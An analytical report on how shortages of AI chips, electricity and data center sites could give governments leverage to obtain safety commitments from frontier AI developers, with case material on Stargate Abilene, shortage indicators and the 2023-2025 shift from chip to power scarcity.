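# Scarce chips, electricity and sites as a source of government leverage over AI developers

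## The inputs to frontier AI and who can withhold them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training these models and running them for customers takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Compute comes from AI chips, processors built for this kind of work, which developers install by the hundred thousand in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. A developer that wants more compute therefore needs chips, electricity and a site. Governments have some say over all three, through export licenses, grid rules, zoning and the land they own. A government that can grant or withhold an input a developer badly wants might get a promise about safety in return. Whether it can do so depends mostly on which input is scarce at the time and whether the developer could get it from someone else.

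### From bare land to running chips

The first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion data center program that involves OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, is in Abilene, Texas. Land clearing began at the end of May 2024, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Lancium handled the land, the site engineering and a 1.2-gigawatt (GW) connection to the Texas grid, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025). Crusoe, a former crypto mining company, constructs the buildings. Oracle owns the chips inside, and OpenAI uses them.

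Crusoe built the power plant on a separate schedule. According to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, it ordered ten gas turbines in December 2024, applied to the Texas environmental regulator for an air permit in January 2025 and ordered 19 more turbines that June. By January 2026 it had finished 360 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity at the site.

Oracle began delivering the first racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, and at the end of September Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running, sixteen months after land clearing began. Epoch AI thinks only one of the first two buildings was fully running by then and the second followed in late December. The other six came on in pairs during 2026, the last two around November 1 by Epoch AI's estimate. The campus then had 824 MW of IT power, which is the power for the computers, excluding cooling and lighting. Its chips were equivalent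 to about a million of Nvidia's older H100s, and the campus had cost an estimated $31.2 billion.

On March 24, 2026, buildings 3 and 4 and the gas plant looked finished from above. But on April 22 Oracle put the operational capacity at 200 MW, which covers only the first two buildings. So for some weeks Crusoe seems to have had finished buildings and available power while running compute did not increase. Satellite images can't show what was missing, which could have been chips, networking or the last of the wiring.

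### What goes into each input

An AI chip combines several products, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) sets out who makes each one. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates the logic wafers that are cut into processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit next to the processor and supply it with data. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step, called advanced packaging (TSMC's version is CoWoS), is needed because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the parts.

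A shortage of any one part holds up the finished chip. Memory has become the most expensive part, rising from about half of component cost at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. SK Hynix had 57% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sales in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in Lapedus's *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) shows SK Hynix still leading in August 2026, with Samsung gaining quickly.

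Electricity can come from the public grid or from a plant at the data center. A grid connection requires approval and a lot of equipment, including substations, and the queues are long. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers all seven US Stargate sites and finds that at least three use on-site gas plants to avoid those queues, which probably saves time and costs more. The Abilene site uses both grid and on-site power.

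A site consists of land, permission to build on it and the finished building. The Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, covers 1,200 acres and will have ten buildings. Permission often comes from local government. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank has a Stargate site, has banned future data centers, and the site in Saline Township, Michigan, has met local opposition.

### Why the scarcest input sets the total

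These inputs are complements: a developer needs them together, and a surplus of one does nothing for a lack of another. As a first approximation,

compute = min(chips, power, sites)

where each term is the number of megawatts that the input could support. For power, that is what the grid connection and the on-site plant can deliver. For sites, it is what the finished buildings can hold. For chips it takes a conversion. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the facility, and on that basis estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. The Abilene numbers can serve as an illustration. Eight buildings share 1.2 GW, so each gets 150 MW. Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 chips per building, which makes 3 kilowatts per chip with everything included, or about 1.2 kilowatts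 for the chip itself.

Suppose a developer has chips for 500 MW, power for 300 MW and buildings for 400 MW. It can run 300 MW. Power is the **binding constraint**, the only input where a small increase would let the developer run more compute now. Extra chips or buildings would sit unused. Another 100 MW of power would raise the total to 400 MW, but any power beyond that would add nothing without more buildings.

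**Leverage**, in the sense that matters for safety policy, is a government's ability to use an input, by granting, speeding up or refusing it, to get a commitment it would not otherwise get. Under the rule, an offer to speed up an input is useful to a developer only if that input is the binding constraint, but a threat to refuse can work with any input if the government can withhold enough of it. Withholding 150 MW of chips from the developer above would change nothing, since the remaining 350 MW is still more than its power supply can run. Withholding 250 MW would make chips the binding constraint and cut the capacity the developer can run by 50 MW. Both offers and threats work only if the developer cannot easily get the same input from someone else.

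The rule applies site by site. A developer can move chips between sites, though not substations, so one with spare chips in Texas may be able to use spare power in Ohio. Megawatts also measure how much hardware can run, not how much work it does. Epoch AI expects Abilene to get about a million H100-equivalents from 1.2 GW, and Shackelford County to get 4.2 million from 2 GW with later chips. That is about two and a half times as much compute per gigawatt, so better chips can partly make up for scarce power.

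### Who can say no

Governments rarely own these inputs. More often they license them, so they can refuse, but only on grounds the law allows. Sometimes they can only pressure whoever has the input.

| Input | Main suppliers | Who can hold it back | What the government has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers and packaging | TSMC | TSMC; Taiwanese and US export authorities | Export licenses; a minority stake for Taiwan |
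| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The suppliers; export authorities | Export licenses |
| Grid power | Utilities, grid operators | Utilities, grid operators, state regulators | Regulation of terms and rates |
| On-site power | Turbine makers, gas suppliers | The suppliers; state air regulators | Permits |
| Sites | Private owners; governments with land | The owner; local councils | Zoning and permits; ownership of public land |

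Taiwan's government has more control over TSMC through export licensing than through ownership. Its National Development Fund is TSMC's largest shareholder, with 1.65 billion shares, as Chang and Huang report for Focus Taiwan. But the fund has one representative on a board of ten, according to TSMC's annual report, so its stake gives it influence rather than control. The government has required export licenses for shipments to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC since June 2025, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026). It has also considered a rule that would restrict the production technology TSMC uses abroad to two generations behind its best, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*.

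US control over the chip supply extends to factories abroad. Sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China have needed US government permission since 2022, but Taiwan did not treat unauthorized exports of the same chips as a crime, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Taiwan's economics ministry planned to align its rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US licensing to goods that foreign factories make with US technology. The United States also restricts what TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix can bring into their plants in China. Under President Biden, the three companies had an indefinite waiver on condition that they met security requirements and disclosed certain information to the US government. Fortune (2025) reported that the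 United States had since withdrawn TSMC's waiver. These waivers are a precedent for trading access for commitments in this supply chain, though they concerned chip factories rather than the safety of AI models.

Export licensing gives the US government much less leverage over a developer that builds at home. Oracle's racks for Abilene were imports, so Washington's power to refuse chips to foreign buyers did not block them. Electricity and land are more obvious sources of leverage over a US site, but authority over them is scattered.

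In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for very large electricity users or propose new ones within 60 days. It left the siting and permitting of power plants and the terms of retail electricity sales to the states. Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* points out that connecting retail customers has historically been a state matter too. ERCOT, which operates the grid that serves Abilene, is not among the six. The company that decides whether to connect a data center is often a utility. In August 2026 Utility Dive reported that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood had accused the utility ComEd of using monopoly power to block a data center in Illinois. A utility's refusal gives a government leverage only if the government can direct the utility.

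### The case for chips, and whether it carries over

The standard argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper argues that compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

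Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They give no such rating, on any property, to data, algorithms or talent. Compute is detectable because serious AI work takes tens of thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable because anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent it from someone who does, and whoever has it can cut others off, whereas anyone can copy published data and algorithms for almost nothing. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory, while nobody has a good way to measure the talent of a research staff. Its supply is also concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020 and that Nvidia had over 90% of the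 market for data center GPUs. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines on which TSMC depends, and new suppliers take years to appear.

They concede that finding a data center does not reveal which models run in it, and that some facilities could be underground. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for governments to use compute to stop dangerous AI development but warn that this leverage may not last. Better algorithms could reduce the number of chips that dangerous work requires, developers could spread that work across many smaller sites, and other countries could build their own chip industries.

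Sastry and colleagues did not apply the same test to electricity or land. Electricity use is fairly easy to detect and measure. Power plants and cooling equipment show up in satellite images, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that uses these images, along with permits, to estimate the capacity of large data centers. Meters can also give regulators an accurate record of how much power a site draws, but not of what the chips did with it.

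The ability to withhold electricity is weaker, because a developer that is refused a connection by a utility can generate its own power. Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Generating their own power doesn't free them from government altogether, since Crusoe still had to apply for an air permit, but it moves the decision from the utility to a state agency.

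The supply of electricity and land is less concentrated than the supply of chips. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that AI data centers cluster in a limited number of favorable regions, mostly in North America, Western Europe and parts of the Asia–Pacific. The customers are therefore concentrated, but no single company supplies their power or land the way TSMC supplies the chips. A utility may be the only one in its territory yet have no control over supply in the next state.

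Land is strictly excludable because an owner or a council can keep a data center off a particular site. It is easy to see and measure, although acreage is a poor guide to compute. But land is plentiful. The seven Stargate sites are in five states. When OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, it directed the capacity to other locations, and Microsoft partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. A town that refuses a project will usually lose it to another town. The refusal may delay the developer by some months, which can matter a good deal if sites or power are the binding constraint, but this is a much smaller threat than the loss of TSMC.

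### What a government might want in return

A **safety commitment** is a developer's promise about security or safety. A government might want the developer to better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that AI projects fell far short of security that could withstand a capable state. A government might also want outside tests before a model's release, reports of serious incidents, or disclosure of large training runs. Sastry and colleagues suggest that both developers and cloud providers could report these runs. More demanding commitments would let inspectors monitor what the chips are doing, or bind the developer to pause under certain conditions.

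Some of these suit a trade for compute better than others. Security and testing take money and some time, and a developer can pay for them while it uses the new capacity. A long pause would leave that capacity idle, so faster access to power is a strange thing to offer in exchange for one.

At Abilene, Crusoe applied for the air permit, Lancium handled the grid connection and Oracle owns the chips. Only OpenAI, the tenant at the end of this chain, can promise anything about how it secures or tests its models. A state or utility that wanted such a promise would have to bring OpenAI into the deal directly, or require the companies it already deals with to write the terms into their contracts.

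## How to tell which input is holding a developer back

A developer's binding constraint is hard to observe because developers rarely publish how many chips they have, how many are running or how much power each site can draw. An analyst can start by asking how much more compute the developer could run if it had one more unit of an input this quarter and nothing else changed.

An analyst can find which input is limiting a site by comparing the megawatts of chips, power and finished buildings that will be usable before the quarter ends. The smallest figure sets the total, so the limiting input is the one for which ten more megawatts would raise that figure. If two inputs tie for smallest, adding to only one of them doesn't raise the total, and the developer needs more of both.

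Which input is holding a developer back depends on the quarter being assessed. An assessment of the current supply should include chips due next month but not a substation that opens in two years. A government that needs two years to deliver a connection should therefore ask which input will be holding the developer back in the quarter when the connection would open.

A separate check for a shortage of money is whether the developer would buy the extra unit at today's price. A developer may have an empty, powered hall because it can't finance the chips, even though Nvidia has chips to sell. It would run the chips if they were free, so by the test above chips are its binding constraint, but an export license or a bigger allocation wouldn't help it.

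The developer usually has the figures, and a government with something to offer can ask for them. Without those figures, an outsider has to rely on five signs: rental and component prices, idle stock, factory utilization, waiting and delivery times, and what executives say.

### Rental and component prices

A GPU's rent is the price of a chip that is already installed, cooled and connected to power. High rents show that usable compute is scarce, but the cause could be a shortage of chips, power or buildings. In October 2026, rents for Nvidia's B200 chip were about 40% above their January low while Amazon was keeping newer Nvidia chips in warehouses for lack of power, according to 龙's *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The stored chips couldn't bring rents down because they added no usable compute.

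Component prices can help separate the causes. If chips are the limit, memory and servers should get more expensive along with rents. If power is the limit, rents can rise while component prices hold fairly steady, because buyers have less reason to bid for chips they can't run. The comparison fails when everything rises at once, as in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported jumps in the prices of memory, data center space and gas turbines. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that sells rental price data and helps buyers find GPUs, so it sees private contracts that others don't, but it also has a commercial interest in the market.

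The choice of price index matters because an index can miss a shortage. Most GPU rental by value happens under privately negotiated contracts, and posted prices often lag behind them. Companies that rent out GPUs on demand usually keep their prices fixed, so in a shortage they sell out before the price moves. In the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the composite price of an H100 went from $2.84 to $2.80 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. Over the same months, the midpoint of one-year contract prices rose by almost 40%, and on-demand H100s sold out in February.

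Other measures also have faults. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* takes the median of each month's listings, so the median can move just because the mix of listings changed. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites sources in China who thought the 40% figure was too high. The best measure an outsider can get is probably the one-year contract price for a single type of chip, read together with the share of on-demand capacity in use.

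Rents can also rise because companies that rent out GPUs struggle to borrow. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) reports that lenders rarely fund a GPU cluster unless a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, has guaranteed the rent, typically for five years. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, paid 5.9% on a loan with Meta's backing, while its unsecured bonds yielded around 10%. Because loans are hard to get without a long guarantee, few companies rent out GPUs for a year at a time, and some ask customers to prepay the whole contract. Short rentals can therefore become scarce and expensive even if TSMC is making as many chips as before. Startups bear most of the cost, since the biggest developers sign the long contracts that lenders prefer.

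Someone who suspects a credit problem can compare one-year and five-year rents for the same chip, and interest rates on loans with and without a guarantee. If both gaps widen, credit is a likely cause. The gap in rents is not enough evidence by itself, because one-year rents also exceed five-year rents when people expect rents to fall.

Falling GPU rental prices can also mislead. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* describes a drop in H100 rental prices from $8 to $2 an hour by 2024, partly because companies that had reserved GPUs resold time they didn't need. These cheap rentals would not have helped a developer looking for one site with power for tens of thousands of chips.

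### Idle stock

Idle stock is the closest thing to direct evidence of which input is holding a developer back. Chips that sit in a warehouse for lack of electricity show that power is the limit, while a powered hall with no chips suggests that the limit is chip supply.

Amazon is the clearest recent case. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) summarizes internal emails that Business Insider reviewed. Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and another $3 billion a month after that. People familiar with the matter said some of its sites had space for more racks but not enough power to turn them on. At least one team had no clear forecast of how its racks would get into data centers.

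The amount of idle hardware is less certain than the headline suggests. The emails list the deliveries Amazon expected, not how many racks lacked power on a given day. Some stock is also normal, since chips, cooling, electrical equipment and permits seldom arrive together. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice", according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026).

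A warehouse full of chips can be a sign that chips are scarce. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data center, but it now takes ownership earlier to secure its supply. It probably wouldn't tie up billions of dollars this way if it could get chips as soon as a site had power. So Amazon seems to have lacked power at some sites in 2026 while also fearing a later shortage of chips.

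Empty halls are just as hard to interpret. Two buildings at Abilene looked finished weeks before Oracle counted them as operational. The trend is more useful than a single observation. If the stock of unused chips equals a few weeks of deliveries and keeps turning over, the chips are probably just waiting to be installed. If the stock grows month after month while every powered hall is full, the developer lacks electricity.

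### Factory utilization

Utilization, the share of a factory's capacity in use, shows whether chipmakers could make more chips soon. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make the most advanced AI chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run at close to 100% and at times above it, because TSMC has pushed the machines past their planned capacity and delayed maintenance. With the lines full, TSMC can make extra chips for one developer only by reducing another customer's share, which it would not have to do at 70%.

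Even then, some customers can get more. TSMC also makes phone chips on its advanced lines, and for years AI companies increased their supply by outbidding phone makers. That gets harder as AI chips take up more of those lines' output.

The wafer lines are also only one step, alongside memory and packaging, and the tightest step can differ between chips. CNAS reports that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of packaging, although packaging had eased for the industry as a whole. Anyone using this sign should check utilization at each step, and then whether buyers are installing the chips they receive, because factories can be full while a buyer such as Amazon has unpowered racks in a warehouse.

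### Waiting and delivery times

Long waits for chips or grid connections usually mean that demand has outgrown supply, but the input with the longest wait is not necessarily the one holding a developer back. A grid connection that takes five years causes no delay for a developer that applied five years ago.

Grid queues are a particularly poor measure of demand. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Energy Department, explains why one project can appear in several queues. A developer may sell space two or three years before it is ready, while the grid upgrades can take five to seven years or more. The developer can't know which utility will be ready first, and relying on a single application is risky. Extra applications cost little unless the utility requires a nonrefundable deposit.

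Latitude Media describes the data center company Flexential negotiating with several power providers at once for this reason. In Texas, a company could join the queue by filling out an information form, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Powell and colleagues cite some analysts who think there are up to ten times more requests than data centers that developers will build.

Some of the surplus comes from speculators rather than real developers who are hedging. Power Magazine describes land brokers and shell companies that have no customer, and often no control of a site, but hope to sell their place in the queue. Exelon, a utility, expects only 22% of its 65 GW pipeline, about 14 GW, to materialize.

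Utilities also differ from one another in how they count requests. In a survey of 24 utilities that Powell and colleagues cite, ten included the full requested capacity in their forecasts, eight included a reduced amount and six left the requests out. A national total built from such forecasts has no clear meaning. Utilities have difficulty making more accurate forecasts, partly because developers conceal their plans from competitors and local opponents, as Utility Dive reports.

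Duplicate requests lengthen the wait for everyone because a utility has to study phantom projects along with real ones, so a developer can face a long wait even when most of the projects in the queue are phantoms. The time that recently connected projects waited and signed agreements with money at risk are both better guides than the number of gigawatts in line. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has designed a new process that evaluates requests in groups to separate mature projects from speculative ones.

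It also matters whether a figure for grid connection waits describes power plants or data centers. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the difficulty is connecting data centers and power plants to the grid. Its figure of 55 months for the median wait in 2023 is for power plants that want to feed the grid, not for data centers that want to draw from it.

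Chip buyers inflate demand in much the same way. During the shortage that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, customers double-booked orders to make sure they got enough. Manufacturers expanded in response and ended up with excess capacity and large losses, as CNAS recounts. In 2026 SemiAnalysis described GPU rental companies that rushed to get hardware before prices rose further, which tightened supply and pushed prices up again. Order books are therefore likely to overstate demand most when chips are scarce. Shipments and large prepayments are harder to inflate.

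### What executives say

Executives know their companies' limits better than outsiders do, but they tailor what they say to their audience. Blaming slower growth on a capacity shortage during an earnings call flatters the company, because it implies that customers want more than it can sell. Executives can also cite an energy shortage to legislators to argue for faster permits. Gillett recalls OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling Congress that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI. In February 2026, Altman said on a podcast that the bottleneck was chips again. He may have been right both times, but a government that had heard only the testimony might have offered him energy when he needed chips.

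Many statements about shortages don't identify which input is short. CNAS lists 16 statements from October 2025 to April 2026 to support its view that chips have become the limit. Seven, including those from the heads of Google and Amazon, mention only a shortage of compute, capacity or supply, and a lack of power could have caused any of these shortages. Another four come from Broadcom, TSMC and Micron, which sell chips or memory and can charge more when buyers believe there is a shortage. The remaining five come from OpenAI and xAI, two developers that buy chips. CNAS's utilization and price data are better evidence than these statements.

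A statement deserves more weight when the speaker had no reason to please the listener, so Amazon's internal emails are more useful than an earnings call. Purchases are also a good check. A company that complains about chips while rushing to order gas turbines probably expects to need power.

### Why the industry's answer can be wrong for a company

CNAS concludes that chips are the tightest limit for the industry in 2026, but adds that each company's limit depends on its contracts, supply agreements and spending plans. In late 2025 Microsoft still named energy as its main concern. A few months later OpenAI executives said that chips had replaced power as their limit. A company that reserved chips early may be waiting for a substation, while a rival whose site already has power may be waiting for memory.

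If companies could freely trade spare chips for spare power, they would all soon be short of the same input. They do rent from each other, but long contracts, credit and location limit how much, so different developers can be short of different inputs. A government therefore can't tell what to offer a particular developer from a headline about the industry.

Smaller causes of delay also matter, because a faster permit does little for a developer that can't find electricians. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) lists slow construction, immature technology and funding pressure alongside power and chips. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists shortages of equipment and labor as well as permit delays. In West Texas, Amazon had to pay for workers' housing because plumbers and electricians were scarce, according to 龙's report.

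An expected shortage of power can also help cause a later shortage of chips. CNAS describes a feedback in which a company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, because it couldn't run more, and chip makers then have less reason to expand. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so if power becomes available sooner than the company expected, chips may become the limit.

A power shortage is harder to detect when a developer plans well for it. The developer orders only about as many chips as it expects to be able to power, so none sit idle, and its cautious orders make chip factories look less busy. To detect the shortage, one has to ask how many chips the developer would have ordered if it had been sure of the power.

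### A developer with chips for 300 MW and power for 200 MW

Suppose a developer has received chips that need 300 MW and has finished halls for all of them on one campus. The utility has connected 200 MW. The developer can run

min(300, 200, 300) = 200 MW.

At Abilene's 3 kilowatts per chip, it owns 100,000 chips and about 33,000 of them are off. An outsider might see the following.

| Sign | What it reads | What it suggests on its own |
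|---|---|---|
| Prices | Rents and memory prices are both high | Compute is scarce, perhaps because of chips |
| Idle stock | A third of the chips are off, and no powered hall is empty | Power |
| Factory utilization | TSMC's advanced lines are full | Chips |
| Waiting times | The chips have arrived; the utility needs another 14 months | Power |
| Executives | They mention "capacity" to investors and "power" to the state regulator | Probably power, from an interested party |

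This developer has idle chips and is waiting for the utility to supply power, so electricity is holding it back. Prices and utilization measure the market as a whole, where chips may well be scarcer.

If a developer has enough chips to use 300 MW but only 200 MW of power, another 100 MW of power would let it run all its chips and get 50% more compute. Another 100 MW worth of chips would double its idle stock without adding any compute, and more halls wouldn't add any either.

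More efficient chips would be an exception, since the developer could replace the chips now running with them. The developer may also be able to get power elsewhere. If it can rent 60 MW of powered space and move chips there, the utility's 100 MW lets it run only 40 MW more than it otherwise could, though it might also save on rent.

If the developer had foreseen the delay and ordered chips for only 200 MW, it would have no idle chips, and an extra 100 MW of power this quarter would add no computing capacity until more chips arrived. The developer could have used all 100 MW if the utility had firmly promised the power early enough for it to order the chips.

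## From scarce GPUs to scarce grid connections, 2023 to 2025

AI developers could not get enough Nvidia GPUs in 2023 because of a bottleneck at a single step in making the chips. By 2025, electricity was scarce, and some developers had GPUs they could not power. Chip parts also ran short again that year.

### Waiting a year for an H100

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. A blogger estimated in 2023 that demand had reached about 430,000 H100s, worth roughly $15 billion, but called the figure a guess, according to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The estimate left out Chinese companies and may have counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company that bought them and once for the customer that rented them. Orders are firmer evidence of demand, and CoreWeave had ordered between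 35,000 and 40,000 H100s. It had also borrowed $2.3 billion with H100s as collateral, which suggests that its lenders expected to be able to resell the chips.

By late 2023, buyers of H100 servers were waiting 36 to 52 weeks, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Nvidia sold nearly half a million H100s and older A100s in one quarter, but a few customers took a large part of the supply. Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft had each bought as many as 150,000 H100s.

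The wait for Nvidia's AI GPUs then shortened quickly. In early 2024 the bank UBS told clients that it had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months*. By April it was 8–12 weeks, the shortest yet, according to the same site's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*. GPU rents also fell, from $8 to $2 an hour, according to Latent Space.

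TrendForce (2024) reported that some companies that had bought H100s in bulk began to resell them, partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft had made GPUs easier to rent. Companies building their own large language models still had trouble getting GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*. The shortage therefore probably lasted longer for frontier developers than the average wait suggests.

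### Why packaging was the tight step

CNAS names advanced packaging as a binding constraint on AI chip production in 2023, and Tom's Hardware also traced the shortage of H100s to TSMC's limited CoWoS packaging capacity. Nvidia could probably have bought more processor wafers that year, but there wasn't enough capacity to package them.

Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, so a designer that wanted more could outbid a phone maker. But almost nobody except AI chip designers uses CoWoS packaging. With few other customers to outbid, TSMC had to build new packaging lines when demand for AI chips multiplied.

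TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging, grew fairly fast. The company planned to double it between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. An industry forecast posted on the hardware site TechPowerUp predicted faster growth, of 150% in 2024 and over 70% in 2025, which would more than quadruple capacity in two years. A shortage of wafers would probably have lasted longer, because new chip factories take years to build.

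US export policy may also have shortened the wait. Nvidia could not ship the full H100 to China, and Tom's Hardware suggested that this left more H100s for other buyers. It wasn't clear, though, that the effect was large enough to explain such a steep fall.

The US government could do little more for an American developer in 2023. It could block chip sales to foreign buyers, but it had no H100s to hand out and no quick way to add packaging lines in Taiwan. Taiwan's government could in principle have cut off everyone's access to packaging by restricting exports, but that would have greatly damaged its own largest company. In practice, Nvidia decided which customers got their chips first.

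### The White House commitments of July 2023

The White House obtained safety commitments during this shortage without offering anyone chips. On July 21, 2023, it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images. The other three commitments were to report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

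The published commitments offer the companies no chips, electricity, land or faster permits. In its fact sheet, the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation, which suggests another source of pressure. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They may have hoped that early promises would lead to milder rules.

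A private understanding about chips might not appear in these documents. But it's hard to see what the government could have promised when Nvidia allocated the chips. Nvidia also signed that September, along with seven other companies. It made promises about AI models but did not agree to favor customers that kept their own promises.

These commitments are a baseline for any later trade because they show what a government could get without giving up anything in return. In 2023 the White House got promises on testing and weight security this way. The companies also gave up little by making them. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4, and the companies accepted no specific security standard and no penalty for breaking their word. A government that gives up something valuable should expect firmer terms, such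 as a security standard that an outsider can check.

### From packaging to memory

The wait for an H100 was short in the spring of 2024, but AI chips in general were not plentiful. Nvidia was preparing its next generation, Blackwell, with dies about twice the size of the H100's, and larger dies take up more packaging capacity per chip. According to Epoch AI, the four big designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI calls this the first major bottleneck, while CNAS dates the packaging shortage to 2023. The two accounts are compatible because Epoch AI's data start in 2024.

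The packaging shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC added lines, and high-bandwidth memory began to limit chip production instead. The four designers' share of the world's supply of this memory jumped in the first quarter and reached nearly 100% in the second half of the year. Each new chip needed more memory than the last. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. As CNAS explains, memory makers were slow to respond partly because they had cut investment in new factories while they were losing money in 2023 and 2024.

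The US government had a clearer effect on the supply of memory than on packaging. China had been a major buyer. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped Chinese customers an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion. New US export controls then closed most of that market, which left more of the scarce memory for American chip designers and, through them, American AI developers. But the controls were meant to hold back China, and the government attached no safety conditions for the American companies that benefited.

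South Korea's government was in a stronger position to withhold memory chips, since SK Hynix and Samsung make most of them. But like Taiwan's government, it would have hurt its own leading companies by doing so.

### Chips that Microsoft could not plug in

Electricity was becoming scarce over the same period. Epoch AI estimated that the power demand of the largest training runs was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and had passed 100 MW. Each new generation of models therefore needed a much larger site than the one before.

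The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who appeared with Sam Altman on the technology podcast BG2 in the fall of 2025 (*All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*). Asked whether the industry might end up with too much compute, Nadella said his biggest problem was power, and finishing buildings fast enough close to it. He said Microsoft could end up with chips in inventory "that I can't plug in", and that this was already his problem. He was short of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling, ready for servers.

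This is good evidence that chips were not holding Microsoft back at the time, because an executive who wants to impress investors has little reason to volunteer that expensive chips are sitting unused. But Nadella did not say how many chips were unused, and a lack of warm shells could come from a shortage of electricity, buildings or both.

Microsoft's own decisions may also have played a part. According to SemiAnalysis, the company built and leased some of the world's largest data centers for OpenAI in 2023–24, then entered what SemiAnalysis calls the "Big Pause". A company that slows its construction will be short of data centers with power a year or two later, even in a region with plenty of electricity.

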